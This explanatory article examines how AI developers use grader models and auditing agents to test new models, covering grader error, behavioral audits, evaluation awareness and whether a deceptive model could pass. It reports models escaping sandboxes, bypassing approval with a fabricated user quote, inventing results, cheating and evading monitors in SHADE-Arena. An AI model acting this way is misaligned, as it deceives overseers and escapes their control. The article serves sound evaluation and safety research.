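# How AI developers use their own models to test, grade and audit new models before release

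## How models are used to test models before release

Before an AI company releases a new large language model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They publish the results in a document called a system card. Much of this testing is too large for people to do alone, so other language models, often the company's own, do part of it. These models play a user who asks for something harmful, attack the new model's safeguards, and read and score the resulting conversations. A model that gives another model's output a score or verdict is called a grader. A model-graded evaluation is a test whose result depends on a grader rather than a person or a fixed answer key.

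The company that wants to release the model usually also picks the grader, writes its instructions and decides which scores to publish. How much this matters depends on where in a test the company makes these choices and how large an error a grader can introduce.

### The system card and the release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish such reports, though some developers call them "model cards" or "model reports". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations, which cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intended),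 its welfare and its general capabilities.

The results affect the release decision mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that Anthropic defines in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model that reaches one needs stronger protections. Staff test several snapshots of the model during training. They combine the automated results with trials of how much the model helps people and findings from outside experts to determine the risk level of the version they plan to release. The card explains how the new model changes the company's most recent risk report, a separate document that covers all of its models.

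Three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says outside input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but the company makes those decisions itself.

### One test from scenario to sentence

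The September card includes a test involving influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, for example through networks of invented citizens on social media. Policy experts at Anthropic first specify the simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. They take the harms from the company's Usage Policy. In each of the sixteen scenarios, the user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Some requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. Staff therefore decide both what counts as harm and how well the simulated user hides it.

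Staff chose Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, to write the user's turns in ten different conversations for each scenario, and the tested model replied. Because Opus 4.6 worded the user's turns, the difficulty of the test depended partly on how persuasive it was. Staff ran the test without the extra safeguards of the finished product, once with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and once with a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's consumer service.

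The tested model's output sometimes includes a guess that the conversation is a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 produced such guesses more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Once the transcript is complete, a person or a model must judge it. A grader model's instructions are called the grader prompt, which includes a rubric defining failure. Developers' staff write these rubrics, and changing one clause can change the result. In the new influence test, for example, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even when the model doesn't complete the request. A rubric that counted only completed requests could give the same transcripts a better score.

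Anthropic names the model that plays the user in this test but not the grader, and it refers readers to an earlier model's card for most of the method. It gives more detail about a separate measurement of how often the new model reasoned during training about how its work would be scored. Claude Opus 4.8 was the grader. Staff gave it a description of the behaviour and the full transcript, and it answered yes or no. They told it to count only cases where the task had not mentioned a grading mechanism, since a model that reads about a grader in its task can be expected to refer to it. This exclusion is reasonable but lowers the count, which readers can take into account only because Anthropic disclosed it.

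In the influence test, a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, and the published figure is the share of conversations that pass. The test has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios, so one verdict changes the figure by about 0.6 percentage points. Even if all 160 passed and were independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Conversations from the same scenario are hardly independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

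Staff also choose which earlier models to compare with the new one. In multi-turn tests without a system prompt, they found Mythos 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the figures for an older model may differ from those in that model's own card.

Anthropic states no pass mark for the influence test, though it does set marks for some others. On two long virology tasks, it considers any score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A notable score does not settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which people at the company decide by weighing all the evidence together. They concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher of two chemical and biological thresholds, citing qualitative reasons such as the model's weak novel ideas and poor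 strategic judgment.

The newsletter author thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to this way of deciding in the case of the November model. In thezvi's account, the numbers go up with each release, and Anthropic then decides whether a threshold has been crossed without telling readers what higher number would have changed its answer. Thezvi thinks most of the resulting decisions are good but questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could have predicted them.

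The last step is to summarize the results. At the front of the September card, Anthropic's staff summarized all the multi-turn results by saying that the model "performed about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences". The weaker areas appear some sixty pages later. Nothing in the summary is false, but a reader who stops there will not know that biological weapons was one of the differences.

### Why developers use graders, and what people still read

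For the alignment part of the September card, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds. If a careful reading takes five minutes, one person would need more than 800 hours, or about twenty working weeks, to read ten thousand transcripts. The next version of the model followed ten weeks later, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that AI developers sometimes test models before release under significant time constraints.

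*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) also lists cost and speed among the reasons graders have spread in research generally, along with their often strong agreement with human judgments. But it warns that graders let people skip thinking about what they are measuring, which arranging a human evaluation forces them to do.

Another advantage of model graders is consistency, since human experts disagree. When three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them with weapons scenarios, two placed it near a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero. A model grader with a fixed prompt at least applies the same instructions to the old and new models, and Anthropic used a single grader in this way to compare Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5. But a grader that misreads a certain kind of answer may repeat the mistake thousands of times.

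Some tests don't need a grader. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the attacker is a helpful-only model, a version without most of the refusal training, and it has 400 calls to get the safeguarded model to help with an attack. An automated check then determines whether the attack worked, for instance by testing whether the files in a directory are encrypted. No comparable check exists for conversations about extremism or self-harm, because assessing them requires judgment.

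People still review a lot of the output themselves. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in each area of harm, and they noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, a pattern that a pass rate would not show. Biology and chemistry specialists, rather than models, score the weapons exercises on a written scale. Staff also check some of the alarming results one by one, as they did with the successful attacks on the model's web browsing.

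### What grader error does to a failure rate

Let p be the true share of conversations in which the model fails. The grader catches a share s of those failures, and it clears a share c of the good conversations. The measured failure rate m then has two parts, the failures that the grader catches and the good conversations that it wrongly flags:

m = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations and its grader seems fairly good, with s = 80% and c = 98%. In 10,000 conversations, the grader catches 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 good conversations. That makes 278 flags, so m = 2.78%. The measured failure rate is almost three times the true one, and about seven in ten flags are false alarms.

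With this grader, a model that never failed would still have a measured failure rate of 2%. But once the true failure rate passes about 9%, the missed failures outnumber the false alarms and the measured rate is too low. At a true rate of 20%, the measured rate would be 17.6%.

Anyone who knows s and c can undo the distortion by solving the equation for p:

p = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Here that gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078/0.78, or 1%. Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way, and call s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The correction needs s + c to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the grader flags good and bad conversations equally often and provides no information.

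When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate is very sensitive to c, the share of good conversations that the grader correctly passes. With a measured rate of 2.78%, the corrected rate is 2.25% if c is 99%, but only about 0.4% if c is 97.5%. The developer therefore can't rely on a guess at c or a figure borrowed from another test. People have to label a sample of transcripts from the same test without seeing the grader's verdicts. The developer can then count how often the grader agrees with them on the failures and, separately, on the good conversations.

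This takes many labels. People would have to label roughly 3,000 good conversations to estimate a c of about 98% to within half a percentage point; with 300, the margin is about 1.6 points. Estimating s is harder because a random sample of 300 conversations from a model that fails 1% of the time contains only about three failures. Staff can look for more among the transcripts the grader flagged, but they must also sample the ones it cleared, because those include the failures it missed. The human labels will also contain mistakes, as the three chemists suggest.

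Grader errors can distort a comparison between two models even when the same grader scores both. Suppose that both models fail 1% of the time and the grader catches 80% of the bad answers from each. Suppose also that it clears 98% of the older model's good answers and 99% of the newer one's, perhaps because it finds the newer style easier to read. The measured failure rate would be 2.78% for the older model and 1.79% for the newer one, so the newer model would appear about a third safer even though both fail equally often.

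This kind of error can account for a small difference between models, but not a large one. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests of whether models reach outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. As an illustration, if the grader above had produced these numbers, the corrected rates would be 1.4%, 1.7% and 47%. Mythos 5 would still be far worse than the other two, but if c differed by 0.2 percentage points between the two newer models, that could explain the whole gap between them.

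### Error, bias and manipulation

Wrong numbers in a system card can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Some are plain measurement errors, unrelated to what anyone hoped to find. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Claude models, discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used the model's reasoning mode because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. Anthropic disclosed the mistake and published corrected results. Anthropic also tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It acknowledges that its automatic scoring may reject some valid designs and accept some that would not work, and it plans to drop the test. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, so the company is giving up a reassuring result, which counts against a self-serving motive.

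Unintended bias is harder to spot, because each decision can be defensible. Suppose a team tries several grader prompts on a model with a true failure rate of 1%. Every prompt catches 80% of failures, but c, the share of acceptable responses correctly passed, varies from 97% to 99%. The measured failure rate then ranges from 3.77% down to 1.79%. If the team keeps adjusting the prompt while the rate looks too high and stops when it looks right, it will tend to end near the bottom of that range. The team may honestly believe it has been removing false alarms, and it may be right, but it cannot know without human labels.

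Deliberate manipulation could produce exactly the same published figure as an unintentional error. Someone manipulating the result picks a prompt because it is lenient, or leaves out a result because it is bad. A single score in a system card cannot show which happened. A run of errors that all favour release would suggest bias, whereas errors in both directions look more like ordinary noise. Establishing intent would require a record of what staff tried, what they discarded and what they knew at the time.

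### What a report should disclose about its graders

Part of that record could be public. Reed and colleagues use STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it identify the model behind a grader and any modifications to it, describe the grading process, and state whether they compared the grader with human graders or other automated ones. They also state what findings would overturn their conclusion and whether they fixed those conditions in advance. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none stated concretely what would overturn the developer's conclusion. More than a year later, thezvi found much the same gap in Anthropic's card.

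Chehbouni and colleagues look more closely at how a grader was developed. Their 45 questions cover the model, the prompt and the scoring, but the most useful ones here are about tuning before the final run. They ask which models and prompts the team tried, whether it reported the results of that phase, whether it changed the evaluation criteria afterwards, and why it stopped tuning. Honest answers would reveal the prompt-picking in the example above, even if it was unintentional. Chehbouni and colleagues also observe that people usually validate a grader by correlating its scores with a reference measure. A correlation is not enough for the correction formula, which needs s and c as separate figures.

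*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines who carries out an evaluation, what access and resources they have, how the developer selects them and who pays. The paper scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, based on how fully they report such details, not on how good the evaluations were. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, compared with 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators.

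## Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

The automated behavioral audit is the broadest test in Anthropic's alignment assessments. An investigator model sets up thousands of simulated situations and converses with the new model in them to draw out bad behaviour. A grader then scores the transcripts. Anthropic summarized the audit's results at the front of its September 2026 card, where it described Mythos 5.1 as slightly less aligned than Claude Opus 5 but better aligned than Mythos 5.

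Anthropic began using auditing agents of this kind in 2025, around the time of its Claude 4 models, and the test has since grown. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outsider's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's audit had 2,300 sessions, about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 scored dimensions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on about 2,100 scenarios and defined 60 metrics.

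### Inside a session

People at Anthropic write most of the scenario descriptions by hand. Many describe attempts to misuse the model or situations where it could misbehave on its own initiative. Others cover routine work for simulated users, or open-ended situations that might bring out surprising rather than harmful behavior.

In a hypothetical test, the investigator checks whether a model asked to free up disk space will delete something it shouldn't. The investigator writes the system prompt and the user's messages. It also invents a file-deletion tool for the model to call and the results the tool returns. If the model stops to ask for permission, the investigator can rewind to an earlier point and try a more impatient user, or start again. One session can contain dozens of conversations, each of which looks separate to the tested model.

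The investigator can also write turns in the tested model's voice, which developers call prefilling. If the conversation so far has the model helping with a fraud, the model may continue. In some sessions the investigator also prefilled the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's commercial users cannot do. The investigator also has a reference library on AI safety, the AI industry, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude, which presumably helps it simulate realistic work at the company.

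In the main runs, the investigator can give the model real tools on isolated computers. Some sessions use a simple Linux desktop, and others use a programming setup such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, sometimes with copies of the company's internal code. Staff also start some sessions from records of real internal work, including cases where a model had acted recklessly, and ask the investigator to explore how the work might continue.

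Anthropic staff chose Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it as investigators for Mythos 5.1. Each ran the conversation scenarios once, which is why there were nearly twice as many sessions as scenarios. Anthropic probably included the helpful-only variant because a model with full refusal training may hold back when playing a criminal. Anthropic averages the scores from both, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 did worse against the helpful-only variant. The choice of investigator matters as much as the choice of grader, because if the investigator is bad at drawing out misconduct, the tested model gets a better score, and even a perfect grader can't correct for that.

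### How transcripts become a score

Mythos 5 was also the grader. It scored every transcript on every dimension that could apply, so a conversation about personal finance also received scores for sexual content and political propaganda. The dimensions include "user deception" (unprompted and intentional deception of users), "approval-gate bypass" (taking an action that needs human approval without getting it), warmth and humour. Mythos 5 was one of the comparison models too, so it graded its own transcripts as well as its successor's, and graders can be lenient towards models from their own family.

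The headline figure is the score for "misaligned behavior", a catch-all for concerning behavior that includes both cooperation with misuse and harmful acts on the model's own initiative. Anthropic treats it as a separate dimension, not a weighted sum of the other scores. The grader scores each transcript on a scale that goes up to 10, and Anthropic publishes the average over all sessions.

Anthropic therefore doesn't have to set explicit weights, but the mix of scenarios has the same effect. Suppose model A averages 3 on misuse scenarios and 1 on everything else, while model B averages 2 on misuse and 1.5 on everything else. If misuse scenarios make up a quarter of the list, A's overall average is 1.5 and B's is about 1.6, so A looks better. If they make up half, A's average is 2 and B's is 1.75, so B looks better, even though neither model's behavior has changed. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 does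 worse than Opus 5 on misuse but better on some other dimensions. A reader would need to know the mix of scenarios to judge how firm the overall ranking is.

Averaging can also hide a serious change in a small part of the test. Suppose 40 of the 4,100 sessions involve biological weapons, and a new model's average score in those sessions rises from 2 to 6. The published average for biological weapons would rise by only 0.04 points, because it also includes the other 4,060 sessions. An average over only the sessions where a danger came up would be more informative. Anthropic says that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

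Anthropic's account of the audit gives no figure for how closely Mythos 5's scores match those of human readers. The company's experts read transcripts too, which should catch gross mistakes, but without such a figure nobody outside the company can correct the average scores.

### The result for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic plots the average scores with 95% confidence intervals and describes most of the differences from Opus 5 as slight. The table shows the direction of the main differences.

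| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 compared with Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned behaviour | Slightly worse | Better |
| Accepting unverifiable claims of authorization | Worse | Similar |
| Misbehaving after prefilled turns | Slightly worse | Better |
| Bypassing human approval | Slightly worse | Better |
| Unfaithful or illegible reasoning | Slightly worse | Better |
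| Trying to leave the sandbox | Similar | Clearly better |
| Motivated reasoning | Similar | Better |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Better | Better |
| Misstating what files or messages contain | Better | Better |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Better | Better |

Mythos 5.1 was more honest about its own work than Opus 5 but more willing to take users at their word. Anthropic calls it worrying that Mythos 5.1 is more likely to go along with a user who claims, without proof, to have permission to attack a computer system.

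With this many sessions, even a tiny difference in average scores can be statistically significant. If scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error on an average of 4,100 independent sessions is about 0.05 points. The margin is somewhat wider when sessions share a scenario. This margin covers only chance variation between sessions, not a grader's consistent misreading of one model's style.

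Anthropic deserves credit for its choice of baseline. It led the executive summary with a comparison to Opus 5, which it had described in that model's card as its most aligned model to date on the audit. It could have led with the more flattering comparison to Mythos 5, the direct predecessor, and reported an improvement.

The audit compares a new model with earlier ones, but Anthropic's account of it gives no score that would stop a release. The results instead support a longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides that argument into claims, including that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is unlikely, given the alignment assessment. In later system cards, staff explain what has changed since the report. For Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi, Anthropic accepted that greater capabilities had weakened this claim but said its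 conclusions had more support than they needed. Thezvi likes the format and mostly agrees with the conclusion, but worries that Anthropic could dismiss one small change after another and keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

### Where staff make choices

Staff choose the scenarios and add new ones as problems come to light. After recent incidents, Anthropic added scenarios and metrics for sandbox escapes, motivated reasoning, and dangerous actions by a model that has convinced itself its surroundings are simulated. These additions make the test harder to pass, so they don't appear designed to flatter the model. They also change what the overall score measures, so scores from different system cards aren't comparable.

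Staff also decide which small differences to mention. They left one borderline result on sensitive content out of the September card because it was within noise. Some such rule is reasonable, because with 60 metrics and a 5% error rate, a comparison of two equally good models would be expected to produce about three "significant" differences by chance. But the same reasoning applies to improvements, and a developer that mentions small improvements while dismissing small regressions would make its model look better than it is. Anthropic reports plenty of slight regressions, so the one omission is poor evidence of bias. A rule fixed before the results came in would guard against bias better than judging each case afterwards.

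The main audit runs test Mythos 5.1 without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the finished product. When one of these classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology or AI research. Staff tested this arrangement on a smaller set of about 720 conversation scenarios. Fable 5.1 with its safeguards scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The older models are less capable of giving dangerous help, so the worse score doesn't necessarily mean the product is more dangerous. Anthropic adds that when scores are this low, the misuse dimensions mostly measure how willing a model is to give slight help.

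### What the audit covers thinly

Two of the seven blind spots Anthropic lists for the audit concern realism. The simulated situations differ in content from real use, and flaws in the sandboxes can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Staff use records of real sessions only sparingly, partly because a transcript produced by one model looks unnatural when presented as another model's history.

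Several other limitations concern how models now work. Some kinds of misconduct may appear only after many turns, or after the system has compressed the earlier part of a task to save space. The audit simulates this compression but includes few very long tasks. It also has few scenarios in which several models work together, and in those the investigator plays every model except the one being tested, which may not reproduce how real agents interact. Most sessions are in English, so the averages give too little weight to misconduct that occurs more readily in other languages. The audit mostly tests jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, as a way for people to misuse the model. It doesn't examine how a jailbroken model might go on to misbehave in subtler ways.

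The last item on the list is impossible tasks. Models sometimes look for a way out of their sandbox when they can't finish a task inside it, and the September audit only partly covered this behavior. Help Net Security reports that in the weakened-sandbox test Anthropic published in November, Mythos 5.1 reached outside in 21% of scenarios. Mythos 5 did so nearly twice as often, so the audit had ranked the two models correctly. But readers could hardly have predicted the 21% figure from the September card. Models could solve most of the test's tasks only by escaping, so the figure also doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 would reach outside in ordinary use.

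Adding more scenarios does not solve the problem of rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has about a one in three chance of including it even once. Anthropic calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Its monitoring of internal use found such rare cases, with Fable 5.1 getting around a restriction to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Outside evaluators, rather than the audit or Anthropic's other internal tests, caught the more serious incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

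### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can run a similar test with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. One model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a section of external comparisons made with Petri.

Researchers can use Petri to test whether a ranking of models stays the same with other investigators and graders. This is a useful check on the method, but it can't reproduce the September figures. The audit that produced them used Anthropic's own code, records of its staff's work and a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, none of which outsiders have. If Petri's results differ from the audit's, the difference could therefore come from the scenarios, the tools or the models. Anthropic could allow a more direct test by sharing a random sample of its audit transcripts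 for people and another developer's model to score without seeing Mythos 5's verdicts.

OpenAI also uses auditing agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for a model's failures. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. Anthropic's audit looks for much the same kinds of misconduct, so they are less likely to be specific to one company's test.

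### When the model recognizes the test

The audit also measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but counts it only when the model puts it into words. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 in line with earlier models on this measure.

Such remarks are an unreliable guide to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a companion to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them in the audit than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model worded them, with no large change in how it reasoned about being tested. Conversely, an overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, mentions test-aware behaviour in Mythos that left no trace in its written reasoning, and argues that safety testing has no method yet for dealing with it.

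Anthropic therefore also examines the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents the text so far at each step. A natural language autoencoder turns these numbers into a description in words. In one audit session, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the autoencoder described the model's internal state at one point as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

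Anthropic published a figure for how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was linked to its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a grader scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals link that awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema credits Anthropic with measuring and acknowledging the problem but finds the wording of the results confusing. Cheema's more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour.

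Recognizing a test could bias a model's score in either direction. In some transcripts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model internally treated a refusal test as fake and complied anyway. In others, it recognized a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. The first pattern makes a model look worse than it might be in real use. The second could make it look better, if it behaved well because of the test.

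Two pieces of evidence from November conflict. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, the models wrote that they were being tested. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8% of runs in which they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

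*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a quick experiment with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. They don't contradict OpenAI's study, because the added line told the model what the test was about, so it couldn't guess wrong.

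Peralice's account also shows how hard such transcripts can be to grade. On a larger set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that the few cases the grader flagged looked at first like false alarms. Closer inspection showed that the flags were correct and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A hurried reviewer might have changed the grader to ignore these cases, wrongly lowering the measured cheating rate even further.

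A model's awareness that it is being tested could hide misconduct from an audit. Suppose staff find misconduct in 2% of sessions, and awareness shapes the model's choices in 43% of all sessions. In the worst case, awareness suppressed all misconduct in that 43%, so the rate in sessions without awareness would be 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. This correction is modest, but it assumes that the two groups of scenarios are equally tempting, which they probably aren't. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview showed clear awareness mainly in cases such as the most extreme scenarios, where an unaware model might have done the most harm.

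### Steering away awareness

Researchers can get round this problem by changing the awareness itself and keeping the scenario fixed. They collect pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and record the model's activations on each. The average difference between the two gives a direction, v, that roughly corresponds to recognizing a test. While the model works through a scenario, they subtract a multiple of it from the activations h:

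h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If the model misbehaves more often after steering, it had probably been behaving better because it recognized the test.

Any large change to a model's activations can make it less coherent, though, which may also increase misconduct. The experiment therefore needs control vectors, which change the activations by the same amount in random or unrelated directions. If misconduct rises by 5 percentage points with the awareness vector and by 4 with the controls, most of the rise isn't due to awareness. Researchers also have to check that the steering worked, for instance by counting how often the model mentions being tested.

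Anthropic has tried this kind of steering on earlier models, with different results. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing awareness increased misaligned behaviour, so the ordinary test had made the model look better than it was. In another Claude model, steering reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on misconduct. This result is more reassuring, though a model can stop mentioning a test and still represent it internally. Because the effect differs between models, a developer can't assume that a result from an older model applies to a new one. Peralice's figures for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that even two releases ten weeks apart can differ sharply.

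Developers can also try to make their tests more realistic. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is working on this, but the company concedes that its ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found its stronger models notice inconsistencies in tool replies more easily, so a setting that fooled one generation may not fool the next. Anthropic's audit has the same problem whenever the investigator has to make up what a tool returns, which is a strong argument for its use of real sandboxes.

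### Could a deceptive model get the same score?

A model with harmful aims could pass the audit by recognizing it and behaving well until release. The grader would correctly score its transcripts as good, so a better grader or ten times as many sessions would make no difference. Anthropic could publish the same figures for this model as for one without such aims. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding its intent or capabilities.

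How much a good score should reassure anyone depends on how likely a deceptive model would be to get one. In terms of odds:

odds of deception after a good score = odds before × P(good score | deceptive) / P(good score | not deceptive)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive, and a non-deceptive model would get a good score 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would slip up often enough to get a good score only 20% of the time, a good score lowers the estimate to about 0.2%. If a deceptive model would also get a good score 95% of the time, the estimate stays at 1%, because the score provides no evidence about deception. The audit would still provide evidence about open misbehavior, which every model in the September comparison showed to some degree.

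Part of Anthropic's reply is that its models are not very good at hiding things. It tested this with SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a monitor, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. In LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines, it succeeded in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it, the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released. Most attempts failed, but a deceptive model could pass the audit just by avoiding doing anything wrong, which is easier than carrying out a secret task in front of a monitor. The results are better evidence of whether monitoring could catch such a model after release.

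A deceptive model might also misbehave too rarely for any audit to detect, but still do so a few times in millions of real conversations. To test whether models can do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time across 4,000 separate samples. In each sample, the model couldn't see the others. When the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one, Mythos 5.1 took the action at a rate below 1% but above zero. In three settings where it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action, whereas a true 1% rate would have produced about 40 cases. This is fairly good evidence against the strategy of misbehaving at random, but a model could instead wait for a sign that it was no longer being tested.

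The white-box evidence bears on the objection more directly, because a model may be able to control what it writes without controlling its activations. In one coding session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run anything. The autoencoder's descriptions of its internal state at those words included "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In other cases, the tool indicated that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it, or that it regarded something as against the rules while describing it as routine. Anthropic considers these findings consistent with those from earlier models and sees no sign of significant misalignment in them. They do show that the method can detect differences between what a model writes and what it represents internally.

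It is much less clear how often the method would miss such a gap. For the September card, staff ran it on transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and a model that behaved perfectly in every test would produce few of those. The activations all came from the early snapshot rather than the released model. A Claude-based investigator looked for the discrepancies, and Claude grouped them before people reviewed them, so this check of the model's internals also depends on Anthropic's own models. With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic extended the method to the audit transcripts themselves, which deals with the problem of checking only suspicious ones.

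Developers can test how reliable a clean audit result is by deliberately training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing whether their auditors find it. In the Risk Report, Anthropic treats its experience with adversarially designed training as a separate argument from the alignment assessment. It concludes only that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

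## Grading answers to harmful requests at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Before a release, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run a simpler test than the behavioral audit. They ask the model for something it shouldn't provide and score the reply. Their published scores are hard to compare because each company chooses its own requests, its own definition of a harmful answer and the version of the product it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates, while Google has published only the change relative to another model.

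### What counts as a safe answer

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main metric is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, reports a similar metric called not_unsafe, for which an automatic grader checks that the model produced no unsafe output.

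Both a refusal and a helpful answer that stays within policy pass such a test. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so developers also need a test of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI plots the two results against each other and finds that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 without doing worse on either test.

Anthropic uses a similar pair of tests. Its harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts where the answer did not help with the requested harm. These prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic measures the over-refusal rate on a matching set of benign prompts.

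OpenAI's grader checks whether an answer breaches policy, whereas Anthropic's checks whether it helps with the harm. They can grade the same answer differently, because a small detail might help without breaching any policy. The standard can also depend on the user. OpenAI has stricter rules for people it believes are under 18, on eating disorders and sexual content for instance, so an answer that passes for an adult may fail for a teenager.

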